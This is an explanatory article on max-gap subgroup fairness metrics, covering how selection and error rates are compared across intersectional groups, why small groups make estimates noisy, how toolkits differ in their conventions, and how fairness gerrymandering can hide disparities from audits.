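# Max-gap subgroup fairness metrics: what they measure, how disparities escape them, and why they are hard to estimate

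## What do fairness metrics compare, and where does chance enter?

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a decision system treats different groups of people. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a follow-up scan, an interview or bail. An auditor is the person or algorithm that checks whether a fixed system's good decisions or mistakes fall unevenly across groups. A max-gap subgroup fairness metric is the largest disparity over a collection of groups, which may include combinations such as women over 60. It is calculated from one percentage per group, which the auditor computes from whatever records are available.

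### Selection rates and error rates

A binary classifier is a rule that takes data about a person and outputs one of two labels, 1 ("positive") or 0 ("negative"). Researchers write the output as Ŷ and the actual outcome it is meant to predict as Y. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans. Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves the applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. Here are invented figures for two groups.

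| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 100 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 600 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 480 | 32 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 400 | 60 |
| Would default, and approved | 20 | 18 |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 480/600 = 0.80 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 20/400 = 0.05 | 18/60 = 0.30 |

(A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.)

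The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier labels positive, regardless of the true outcome Y. The true positive rate is that share among group members with Y = 1, here the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. The false positive rate is the share among those with Y = 0, here the share of future defaulters whom the bank approves. The false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank turns away, is 1 minus the true positive rate.

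Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when every group has the same selection rate. The bank passes, with a rate of 0.50 in both groups, even though 18 of its 50 loans in group B go bad, against 20 of 500 in group A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticised statistical parity because a lender can satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen without malice, because a classifier with little training data on a group will tend to choose badly there. They also objected that the criterion can forbid a perfect classifier. In the table, a bank that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates parity.

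Equality of error rates avoids both problems. It requires groups to have the same false positive rate, the same true positive rate, or both (Hardt and colleagues call requiring both "equalized odds"). A perfect classifier always satisfies it. The bank in the table violates it because its false positive rates are 0.05 and 0.30.

Unequal error rates may not be evidence of bias. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) traced this difference to the groups' different rates of reoffending. When those rates differ, a tool whose ratings correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups will produce unequal error rates.

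For example, suppose a tool flags 60% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 500 reoffend, it flags 300 of them and 200 of the others, so the false positive rate is 200/500, or 0.40. In a group of 1,000 where 400 reoffend, it flags 240 of them and 160 of the others, so the rate is 160/600, or 0.27.

*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, answers this criticism by arguing that unequal error rates still show who bears the burden of the mistakes. The two positions are compatible, because a gap in false positive rates can show who bears that burden without showing what caused the gap.

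Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), compares people instead of groups. Two people who are similar for the task should get similar decisions. This requires an agreed measure of similarity, and Dwork and colleagues said that justifying this measure was one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

### Two meanings of "equal opportunity"

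Hardt and colleagues (2016) introduced the name "equal opportunity" for equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. *Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide for the fairness toolkit Fairlearn, uses the name in the same way. But two papers central to the study of max-gap metrics define it as equal false positive rates: *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) and *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The bank above satisfies equal opportunity exactly under the 2016 definition but fails badly under the other one.

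Both usages could arise because "positive" means different things in different fields. In lending, it is the label people want, but in criminal justice it usually means "high risk", so the people who deserve the good decision are those with Y = 0. Giving deserving people an equal chance of the good decision then means giving people with Y = 0 an equal chance of a negative label, which is the same as equalizing false positive rates. *Classification* describes this inversion as a frequent source of confusion. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) separates the two usages by listing "equality of opportunity" once for the positive class, where it equalizes true positive rates, and once for the negative class, where it equalizes false positive rates. Naming the rate is simpler, provided the reader also knows which outcome counts as positive.

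### Counting intersectional groups

Considering sex and race separately gives only a few groups to compare, but each person belongs to more than one of them. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality concerns the forms of disadvantage particular to people in more than one protected category. A classifier can also appear fair on each attribute alone while treating people with some combination of attributes badly. Auditors therefore want rates for intersectional groups, which are defined by the values of several attributes together.

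The number of such groups grows fast as attributes are added. Each binary attribute doubles it, so d binary attributes give 2^d groups, and ten give 1,024. For attributes with more than two values, the numbers of values are multiplied together, so two sexes, five racial categories and six age bands give 60 groups.

That count covers only the groups that fix a value for every attribute. An auditor who also wants broader groups, such as all women or all women over 60 regardless of race, has three choices for each attribute: yes, no or ignore. This makes 3^d − 1 groups, excluding the one that ignores every attribute and so contains everybody. There are 8 such groups for two attributes and 59,048 for ten.

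The number of people in a dataset does not grow with the number of groups. If 5,000 people were spread evenly over 1,024 groups, each group would have about five. Real populations are spread far less evenly, so many groups would be empty. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for examining a model's performance group by group, has the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. It does not examine groups below the minimum size.

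### Observed rates and true rates

The rates in the bank's table describe how the classifier treated 1,100 particular applicants. A group's true rate is its rate across the whole population that the classifier is meant for, while its observed rate is its rate in the audit sample, the records that the auditor happens to hold. If the auditor drew another 1,100 applicants from the same population and ran the same classifier, the observed rates would be a little different.

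Much of the early work on fairness criteria deliberately ignores this difference. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that two groups, two outcomes and two decisions give only eight numbers to estimate, and that reasonably balanced data allow very accurate estimates, so they treated the numbers as known. That simplification is sensible for two large groups. With 1,024 groups, there are 4,096 numbers, and most must be estimated from a handful of people. Chance is still often ignored even where the simplification is no longer justified. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that fairness metrics are ordinarily reported as single numbers, although they are noisy estimates from finite samples.

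The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically lands from the true one. For a rate p measured on n people drawn independently, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The p(1 − p) part is largest at p = 0.5, where each person's result is hardest to predict, and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Because n is under a square root, making the standard error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people. A rate of 0.5 has a standard error of √(0.25/50), about 0.07, when measured on 50 people, and about 0.007 when measured on 5,000.

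A fairness metric compares rates between groups, so the noise in each rate affects the comparison. If two groups of 50 people both have a true selection rate of 0.5, each observed rate has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. An observed gap of ten percentage points can therefore easily arise by chance, without any unfairness.

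It is also easy to overestimate n, because some rates are computed from only part of a group. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold for classification* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct denominator for each performance measure. The true positive rate uses only people with Y = 1, and the false positive rate uses only people with Y = 0. The bank's group B has 100 members, but its false positive rate is computed from 60 of them and its true positive rate from the other 40, with standard errors of about 0.059 and 0.063. If only five members of a group would default, its false positive rate is computed from five people, however large the group is.

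### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it. For an observed rate of 0.5, the interval is roughly 0.36 to 0.64 with 50 people and 0.486 to 0.514 with 5,000.

The 95% describes the procedure. If auditors drew many samples from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People very often read it as a 95% chance that any one interval contains the true rate, a mistake that *Common mistakes in biostatistics* warns against.

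In the bank example, the interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.03 to 0.07 for group A and from 0.18 to 0.42 for group B. The observed gap is 0.25, with an interval from about 0.13 to 0.37, so chance is a poor explanation for it, even though one of the rates is based on only 60 people. The true positive rates in the table are both 0.80, but the interval around that gap of zero extends about 0.13 in each direction. Creditworthy applicants in group B could therefore still be ten percentage points less likely to get a loan. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* makes the general point that overlapping intervals do not show two rates to be equal. This is especially important for auditors, who are usually hoping to find equality.

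Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a 95% interval no wider than 0.1 from end to end. For a true positive rate near 0.80, this takes about 246 people with Y = 1. Because 40% of group B would repay, the auditor would need about 615 members of that group to find 246 who would repay, but the group has only 100 members.

The formula breaks down in very small groups. Suppose a classifier makes no false positives among the eight people in a group with Y = 0. The observed rate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width. The Wilson score interval, which *meval* uses for rates of this kind, runs from 0 to about 0.32 on the same data, which better reflects the uncertainty. Another common method, the bootstrap, redraws the sample at random from itself many times, allowing repeats, and measures how much the rate varies. Here its interval would also have no width, because every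 redrawn sample would contain no false positives. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable when samples are extremely small.

Real evaluations sometimes include small groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tested fairness corrections for early warning systems controlled by outside vendors, had 42 people of unknown gender in its test set and computed bootstrap intervals for every group's rates. With 42 people, a selection rate near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and error rates generally have wider margins because their denominators are smaller. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing subgroup disparities with confidence intervals and the number of people in each subgroup. When the data are too limited to certify a disparity, it recommends treating the subgroup as unresolved rather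 than fair.

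## What exactly is a max-gap metric?

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) calls the rate within one group a base metric, and a number that summarises the rates across groups a meta-metric. A max-gap metric is a meta-metric that reports only the largest disparity. Summaries are useful because even an auditor who knew every group's true rate exactly would find it hard to tell from a list of 60 rates, or 1,024, whether one classifier treats people more evenly than another. Lum, Zhang and Bower note that developers may have to make that judgment for hundreds or thousands of candidate models.

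### The definition, piece by piece

Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with a "quality of service" function, L, which takes one person's record (features, group, true outcome Y and the classifier's label Ŷ) and returns 0 or 1. For selection rates, L is 1 when Ŷ = 1. The auditor also chooses whose records to average, such as everyone's or only those of people with Y = 0. The average of L within group g is that group's rate, r(g). The name "quality of service" can mislead, because for a false positive rate L = 1 marks a mistake.

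Each group also gets a weight, w(g). The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, but otherwise the auditor is free to choose them. They can match the groups' shares of the population, or all be equal, or be larger for groups that a policy aims to protect. The rest is arithmetic:

- The weighted average r̄ is the sum of w(g) × r(g) over all groups.
- The gap of group g is Δ(g) = |r(g) − r̄|.
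- The max-gap is the largest Δ(g) over all groups in the collection G.

Statistical parity and equality of false positive rates are both special cases. In each, L is 1 when Ŷ = 1. Averaging L over everyone gives the largest gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate. Averaging only over people with Y = 0 gives the largest gap in false positive rates, and averaging only over people with Y = 1 gives the largest gap in true positive rates.

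These special cases require each group's weight to be its share of the people being averaged over, because only then does the weighted average equal the overall rate. In the bank example, 400 of the 460 future defaulters are in group A and 60 are in group B, so the weights for the false positive rate should be 0.87 and 0.13. The average is then 38/460, or 0.083, and group B's gap is 0.217. With equal weights, the average is 0.175 and both gaps are 0.125, even though the bank's decisions are the same.

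The groups in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' work do not overlap, because each person has exactly one combination of attributes. If groups do overlap, as "women" and "women over 60" do, their shares can add up to more than 1 and cannot serve as weights, but the auditor can instead use the overall rate directly as the reference. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) use this reference in what they call the typical definition of fairness, which requires every group's performance to be within some small ε of the performance on the whole dataset.

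### Four ways to measure the same disparity

Suppose groups A, B and C each have a selection rate of 0.50 and group D has a rate of 0.30. With equal weights the average is 0.45, so D's gap is 0.15 and each other group's gap is 0.05. If D has a weight of 0.05, the average rises to 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.49, and D's gap becomes 0.19.

| Variant | Equal weights | D has weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
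| Max-gap (largest distance from the average) | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Max-min difference (largest rate minus smallest) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ratio (smallest rate divided by largest) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Signed pairwise gap (D minus A) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Only the max-gap depends on the weights. A group pulls the average towards its own rate in proportion to its weight, so its gap is (1 − w(g)) times the distance between its rate and the average of all the other groups. For D that is 0.75 × 0.20 in one column and 0.95 × 0.20 in the other. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) makes the related point that comparisons with an overall average will most often pick out minority groups, because the majority largely determines the average. (Some metrics also multiply each gap by the group's share, which works in the opposite direction.)

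When rates are close to 0, their ratio can show a large disparity even though their difference is small. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, examined a classifier that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam. Its false negative rates ran from 0.002 for Asian women to 0.065 for Black men. The difference is about 0.06, which many auditors would tolerate, but the ratio is below 0.04, where 1 means perfect equality.

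However, the ratio also depends on whether the auditor compares false negative rates or true positive rates. The true positive rates for the same two groups are 0.998 and 0.935, and their ratio is 0.94. The difference is 0.06 either way. Both ratios are correct, because Black men who passed were about 27 times as likely as Asian women who passed to get a prediction of failure, and nearly as likely to get a correct prediction. The ratio also depends on which rate is divided by which. Lum and colleagues divide the largest by the smallest, which would turn the 0.60 in the table into 1.67.

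### What current toolkits compute

The formal definition uses distance from the average, but several widely available toolkits use the max-min difference by default. Fairlearn's method for comparing groups subtracts the smallest rate from the largest unless the user selects "to_overall", which gives the largest distance from the overall rate. Fairlearn's demographic parity function has the same default. For equalized odds, it calculates the max-min difference in true positive rates and in false positive rates, and returns the larger of the two.

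PyTorch's *SubgroupDifference* also returns the largest difference between any two groups, and its *DemographicParityDifference* applies this to selection rates. In the statistical language R, tidymodels' *Demographic parity* takes the range of the groups' selection rates by default, though users can substitute their own summary. Oracle's *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model* lets users choose the maximum over all pairs of groups, the mean, or the full list.

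Other tools report ratios or signed gaps. Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* gives ratios for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Amazon Web Services compares a favoured group with a disfavoured one on a scale from −1 to +1, and IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* (2025) compares monitored groups with reference groups. A signed gap shows which group is ahead, but someone has to choose the two groups beforehand.

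Readers may want to compare a ratio with the four-fifths rule in US federal employment regulation, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as initial evidence of discrimination. The worked example's ratio of 0.60 would fail this test. Fairlearn's guide warns that the threshold is not valid outside that setting, and that even there a violation does not prove illegal discrimination.

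### How far apart can the variants be?

The max-gap and the max-min difference can never differ by more than a factor of two:

max-gap ≤ max-min difference ≤ 2 × max-gap.

To prove this, let M be the highest group rate and m the lowest. The weighted average r̄ lies between m and M, as does every group's rate, so no group is further than M − m from the average. This proves the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand inequality, we can write M − m = (M − r̄) + (r̄ − m). Each bracket is one group's gap, so neither exceeds the max-gap, and their sum is at most twice the max-gap.

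The max-min difference is exactly double the max-gap when the average is midway between the extremes. Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, a page from an older user guide, gives an example with selection rates of 0.6 and 0.2 and an overall rate of 0.4, so the max-gap is 0.2 and the max-min difference is 0.4. The two measures are nearly equal when almost all the weight is at one extreme, as with the 0.19 and 0.20 above.

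This can mislead Fairlearn users because the toolkit uses one convention for training and another for measurement. Its training constraints limit each group's distance from the overall mean, by default to 0.01. A classifier can meet that limit on a dataset and still score 0.02 on the same data under the default measurement.

The left-hand inequality holds only when the reference rate lies between the smallest and largest group rates. If an auditor examines only two groups, both with a rate of 0.30, and compares them with an overall rate of 0.50, the max-gap is 0.20 but the max-min difference is 0. The right-hand inequality holds for any reference rate.

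Adding groups to the collection can never lower the max-gap if the reference rate stays fixed, because all the old gaps are still in the list. The max-gap can fall if a new group changes the reference rate. Suppose a fifth group with a rate of 0.30 joins the worked example and all five groups have equal weights. The average drops from 0.45 to 0.42, and the max-gap falls from 0.15 to 0.12, even though the auditor has just found another badly treated group. The max-min difference has no reference rate, so adding groups can never lower it.

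### Why take the maximum?

An auditor could instead average the gaps or compute the variance of the rates across groups. Lum and colleagues list both as possible meta-metrics, and note that all the ones they examined tend to come out too high when the rates are noisy. The choice of meta-metric makes a large difference when there are many groups. The two cases below each have 100 equally weighted groups, and every group has a rate of either 0.50 or 0.30.

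| | 1 group at 0.30 | 50 groups at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Max-gap | 0.198 | 0.10 |
| Average gap | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.0004 | 0.010 |

If one group out of 100 is treated badly and the other 99 have nearly identical rates, the average gap and the variance are both close to zero. For example, the average gap can be 0.01 even though one group has a gap of 0.50. The main practical reason to use the maximum is that a small maximum means every group's gap is small. If the max-gap is 0.01, every group is within one percentage point of the average.

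Max-gap metrics also have a moral justification. Himmelreich and colleagues propose a requirement they call minimal justice, which says that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, particularly groups that have historically faced discrimination. An average gap weighted by population share serves this requirement poorly, because a group with 1% of the population gets only 1% of the weight. Ghosh and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls to support comparing the best- and worst-treated groups. Worst-case measures are also common in applied work. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, reports that evaluations of speech recognition widely use the largest pairwise gap between groups, sometimes dividing it by a reference error rate to compare languages.

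The appeal to Rawls supports a slightly different measure from a max-gap metric. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that Rawls's principle allows inequalities and aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, whereas a gap measures inequality. If the bank in the worked example cut the selection rate of groups A, B and C from 0.50 to 0.30, every gap would disappear, but nobody in group D would be better off. The lowest group rate would stay at 0.30, so it is the better measure for someone who cares about the worst-off. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) measures accuracy both ways, using the max-min difference and the accuracy of the worst group.

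The group with the largest gap may be favoured rather than disadvantaged, because the metric uses the absolute value of each gap. If group D had a selection rate of 0.70 instead of 0.30, the equal-weight max-gap would still be 0.15, but D would be favoured. An auditor who sees the same figure before and after a correction therefore cannot tell whether the correction failed or went too far.

### What a single number leaves out

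The table of 100 groups also shows the main weakness of the maximum. The max-min difference is 0.20 whether one group or fifty are at the bottom. The max-gap halves as the number of badly treated groups rises from one to fifty, because those groups pull the average closer to their own rate. In a smaller example from *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 produce the same max-min difference as rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, although the middle group is far worse off in the first case.

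The number also does not depend on which groups are affected. Swapping the labels "Black women" and "White men" in the data would not change it. The same paper describes this as surprising for a metric meant to deal with intersectionality, given the history of these groups.

Its 2022 experiments show that the largest gap between groups can shrink while one group stays ahead of another. The experiments used classifiers that predict income from US census data and compared four groups defined by race and sex. With an ordinary classifier, the largest difference in true positive rates was 13.9 percentage points. Four of the five fairness algorithms reduced this to between 2.8 and 6.7 points. Yet under every algorithm, the group with the most positive outcomes in the data still ranked above the group with the fewest, on average over repeated runs. A difference of three points may be tolerable in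 one system, but the disadvantage accumulates if many systems put the same group behind.

These objections apply to reporting the maximum alone, and an auditor who has calculated it already has the rate for every group. Fairlearn can return the full table of rates, and Oracle's code can return the gap for every pair. But a table of 1,024 rates is too long to read after each training run. For such cases, *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* recommends reporting one or two other figures alongside the maximum, such as the ranks of the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive outcomes in the data.

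## How can a classifier look fair on every listed group and still be unfair?

A max-gap metric covers only the groups in its collection. If an auditor lists men, women, black people and white people, the metric can be zero while the classifier rejects every black woman. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering. A gerrymandered classifier appears fair on each listed group but badly violates the fairness criterion on other groups, such as intersections of the listed ones.

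### Two disparities that cancel out

In their example, a population is split evenly by race and by sex. The two attributes are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. The classifier selects all black men and all white women, and nobody else.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| White | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
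| Both races | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An auditor who examines one attribute at a time sees only the right-hand column and the bottom row, where every rate is 0.50. The max-gap is 0 over those four groups but 0.50 over the four intersections, the largest possible gap when the overall rate is 0.50. The auditor can miss disparities in error rates in the same way. If half the people in each combination have Y = 1, the false positive rates equal the rates in the table.

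A broad group's rate can hide disparities because it is a weighted average of the rates inside the group. The women's rate of 0.50, for example, is the average of 0 for black women and 1 for white women. Averaging cannot create differences, though, so if every intersection is within 0.02 of the overall rate, all women and all black people must be too. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) states more generally that fairness across the full intersections guarantees fairness for every single attribute and every smaller combination of attributes, but the reverse is not true.

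### Why checking pairs or triples may not be enough

Adding every pair of attributes to the list would reveal that the classifier in the table is unfair, but an unfair classifier with a slightly more complicated rule would still look fair on every listed group.

Suppose there are d independent attributes, each splitting the population evenly into people with a 0 and people with a 1. The classifier selects everyone who has an even number of 1s. (With two attributes, this is the example above, if being black and being male each count as 1.)

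Any group that fixes fewer than d of the attributes leaves at least one free, so each kind of person in the group can be paired with the kind that differs only in that free attribute. Changing one attribute changes the number of 1s by one, so the classifier selects exactly one kind from each pair. Both kinds are equally common, so the group's selection rate is 0.5 and its gap is 0. A group that fixes all d attributes contains only one kind of person, so its selection rate is 0 or 1 and its gap is 0.5.

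Under the even-number rule with ten attributes, 58,024 of the 59,048 possible groups have a gap of zero, and the other 1,024 have a gap of 0.5. An auditor could check every combination of up to nine attributes and find no gap.

Each of those 1,024 groups holds less than 0.1% of the population, but the even-number rule can also hide disparities in much larger groups if it uses fewer attributes. Suppose the auditor has ten attributes on record and the classifier applies the rule to only four of them. The auditor checks all 1,160 groups defined by one, two or three attributes and finds that every gap is zero. Yet the classifier accepts everyone or rejects everyone in each of the 16 groups defined by those four attributes, and each of these groups holds 6.25% of the population.

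Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an even-number rule, but this worst case proves that finding no disparities in small combinations of attributes doesn't guarantee there are none in larger ones, unless the auditor can assume something more. Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) reports about 56 million possible groups for the 12 protected attributes in a census dataset of 138,554 people. Researchers have therefore developed algorithms that search for badly treated groups without listing them all.

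### By intent or by accident

Kearns and colleagues described gerrymandering as "intentional or inadvertent". An employer who has to report selection rates by race and by sex could deliberately offset the rejection of black women by accepting more white women and more black men. (Manipulating the list of groups is another way to hide a disparity.)

A training algorithm can produce such a classifier without anyone intending it. Suppose it looks for the most accurate classifier whose selection rates are equal for men and women and for black and white people. If the most accurate classifier without this constraint would select few black women, the algorithm has to equalize the rates, and it may lose the least accuracy by selecting more white women and black men rather than more black women. Deleting race and sex from the inputs does not prevent this, because other features, such as a person's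 address, can act as proxies for them.

Disparities can also cancel when nobody has imposed a fairness constraint. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They randomised experience, education and skills, and used names that signalled race and sex. Black candidates scored only 0.074 points below white candidates on average. The breakdown by sex was very different:

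| Average score compared with white men | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

Being black lowered men's scores by 0.303 points and raised women's by 0.156. The average of the two effects is −0.074, so an audit by race alone would have shown about a quarter of the penalty for black men. The disparity was only partly hidden, because an audit by sex would have found women 0.452 points ahead. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but if an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get a job than similar white men, when the average chance is about 35%. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a later summary covering several models, reports that all of them favoured women and that most scored black men below white men.

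### How common are hidden gaps in real data?

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) ran the first systematic test in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. They used four datasets, on violent crime in US communities, law students' bar exam results, school students' course performance and adults' incomes. On each, they trained classifiers to equalize false positive rates only across groups defined by a single attribute. They then searched for badly treated subgroups, each defined by taking a weighted sum of 3 to 18 protected attributes and including everyone whose sum was above a cutoff.

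On three of the four datasets, these classifiers treated subgroups much less equally than classifiers trained for subgroup fairness. The exception was the law school data, where training for fairness on single attributes was almost enough to produce subgroup fairness too. The number of protected attributes does not explain the exception, since the law school data had four, while the income data had three and showed a large difference.

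The sizes of the gaps are harder to judge because the study reported weighted gaps, which multiply each group's gap by its share of the population (here counting only members with Y = 0). With no fairness constraint, the worst weighted gap on the communities data was 0.026, equivalent to a gap of 26 percentage points in a group with a 10% share. On the school data, which covered just 396 students, training on single attributes never brought the worst weighted gap below 0.002, while training on subgroups brought it to 0. That difference is equivalent to only two percentage points in a group with a 10% share. All the results are for the training data, so they do not show how large the gaps would be for new people.

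Except on the school data, reducing single-attribute disparities also partly reduced subgroup disparities. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar partial benefit in models that predicted which patients at two Boston emergency departments would need a hospital bed. In the larger dataset, of 160,016 visits, the average false negative rate across intersectional groups was 0.142 with no correction. Correcting for ethnoracial group and gender separately lowered it to 0.132, and correcting for their intersections lowered it to 0.125. Separate correction therefore gave more than half the improvement of intersectional correction, but an average across groups doesn't show what happened to the worst-treated group.

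A fairness correction can also improve the numbers an audit reports while making results worse at the intersections of the listed groups. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested four correction methods on US census data. In 31,154 cases, a method reduced a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of these, either the corresponding gap between race-and-sex groups grew by at least a point or accuracy in the worst-off group fell by at least half a point.

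The 69.9% figure is poor evidence that corrections accidentally push unfairness into intersections, because intersectional measures often worsen without any correction. When Tomar reran the ordinary model with a different random seed and a fresh sample of records, some race and sex gaps shrank by chance, and the intersectional measures worsened in 55.0% of those cases. Nearly all the excess over 55% came from one correction method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. That method mostly made the model worse for everybody, lowering overall accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Among the few of its results that kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's, intersectional measures worsened in 61.7% of cases, with a confidence interval that included 55%.

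Auditing attributes separately can sometimes reveal the causes of an intersectional gap. Suppose a language model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add up, a Muslim woman's profile is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, further than either attribute alone would put her. Many audits would flag this as intersectional bias, but an auditor looking at sex and religion separately would already have found both causes. When attributes are independent and their effects only add up, having no gap on any individual attribute implies having no gap on any intersection. For independent attributes, gerrymandering therefore requires an interaction, meaning that the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

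Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested for such departures. They described 10,000 fictitious Indian people with six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity, and had 13 open language models answer 82 questionnaire items about each person. Of the 738 pairs of attribute values with enough data, an average of 3.0% showed an interaction. The usual criterion flags a pair if it is further from the reference than either attribute alone. Under the same statistical treatment, it flagged 7.1% of pairs, most of them different ones. The criterion does even worse with the statistical test that auditors normally use. On artificial data with no interactions, that combination flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset, while the new method flagged 0.09.

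The interactions that survived were concentrated, with gender identity and sexual orientation the largest pairing in every model. When Rahul and colleagues changed the attributes of individual personas directly, they also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models, which the main test had too little data to detect. The study measured models' assumptions about people, which may differ from how the models would treat those people in a decision. It also tested only pairs of attributes, so it would miss a rule that depends on whether a person has an even number of three attributes.

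### When do single-attribute results limit the hidden gaps?

A subgroup's size limits how far its selection rate can differ from the broader group's. If a subgroup makes up a fraction f of a group with selection rate r, its own rate must lie between 1 − (1 − r)/f and r/f, because the subgroup cannot contain more selected or rejected people than the whole group does. If men have a rate of 0.50 and 90% of them are white, white men's rate must be between 0.44 and 0.56. If only half of the men are white, white men's rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1, which is why the two-by-two example can be so extreme.

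A tighter limit needs assumptions. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) measure the unfairness between two groups as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio of their chances of getting a particular label. Equal chances give 0, and a chance twice as high gives 0.69. Intersectional unfairness is the largest such value over all labels and all pairs of full intersections. A single attribute's unfairness is the largest value over that attribute's groups.

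They proved that intersectional unfairness is at most the sum of the single-attribute values if two conditions hold:

- The attributes are independent of one another in the population.
- The attributes are also independent among people who received the same label.

Suppose the overall selection rate is 0.20, with rates of 0.24 for men, 0.16 for women, 0.22 for white people and 0.18 for black people. If sex and race are independent both in the population and among selected people, each intersection's rate is the overall rate times a factor for sex and a factor for race, where each factor is the group's rate divided by the overall rate. White men's rate is 0.20 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 0.264, and black women's is 0.20 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144. The ratio between these two rates is the ratio of men's rate to women's times the ratio of white people's rate to black people's, so its logarithm is the sum of the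 logarithms of those two ratios.

Even when race and sex are independent in the population, a classifier can look fair on each and still be unfair to combinations of the two. In Kearns and colleagues' example of this, every selected man is black and every selected woman is white. The unfairness values for race alone and sex alone add up to 0, but the true intersectional unfairness is infinite because black women and white men have zero chance of selection.

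Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data almost never satisfy both conditions. For a binary classifier, both can hold exactly only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. Suppose selected people were more often male and more often white than rejected people. Even if sex and race were independent among selected people and among rejected people, men would be white more often than women in the combined population, which contradicts the first condition.

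Their more general theorem drops the independence conditions and adds a penalty for departing from them. It uses a number s*, which grows as the attributes become more dependent, either in the population or among people with the same label. Choose a label at random, as often as the classifier gives it, and then draw two people independently from those who received it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unfairness between their groups is at most

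(sum of single-attribute values) + 2√2 × s*/√δ,

where the sum is taken for whichever label makes it largest. With δ = 0.1, the penalty is about 8.9 × s*. An s* of only 0.1 would multiply the permitted ratio between two groups by about 2.4.

The guarantee also compares only people who received the same label, so a small bound cannot rule out gerrymandering. In Kearns and colleagues' example, everyone selected belongs to a group with a selection rate of 1, and everyone rejected belongs to a group with a rate of 0. Any two people with the same label therefore come from groups with the same rate, and the measured unfairness between them is zero.

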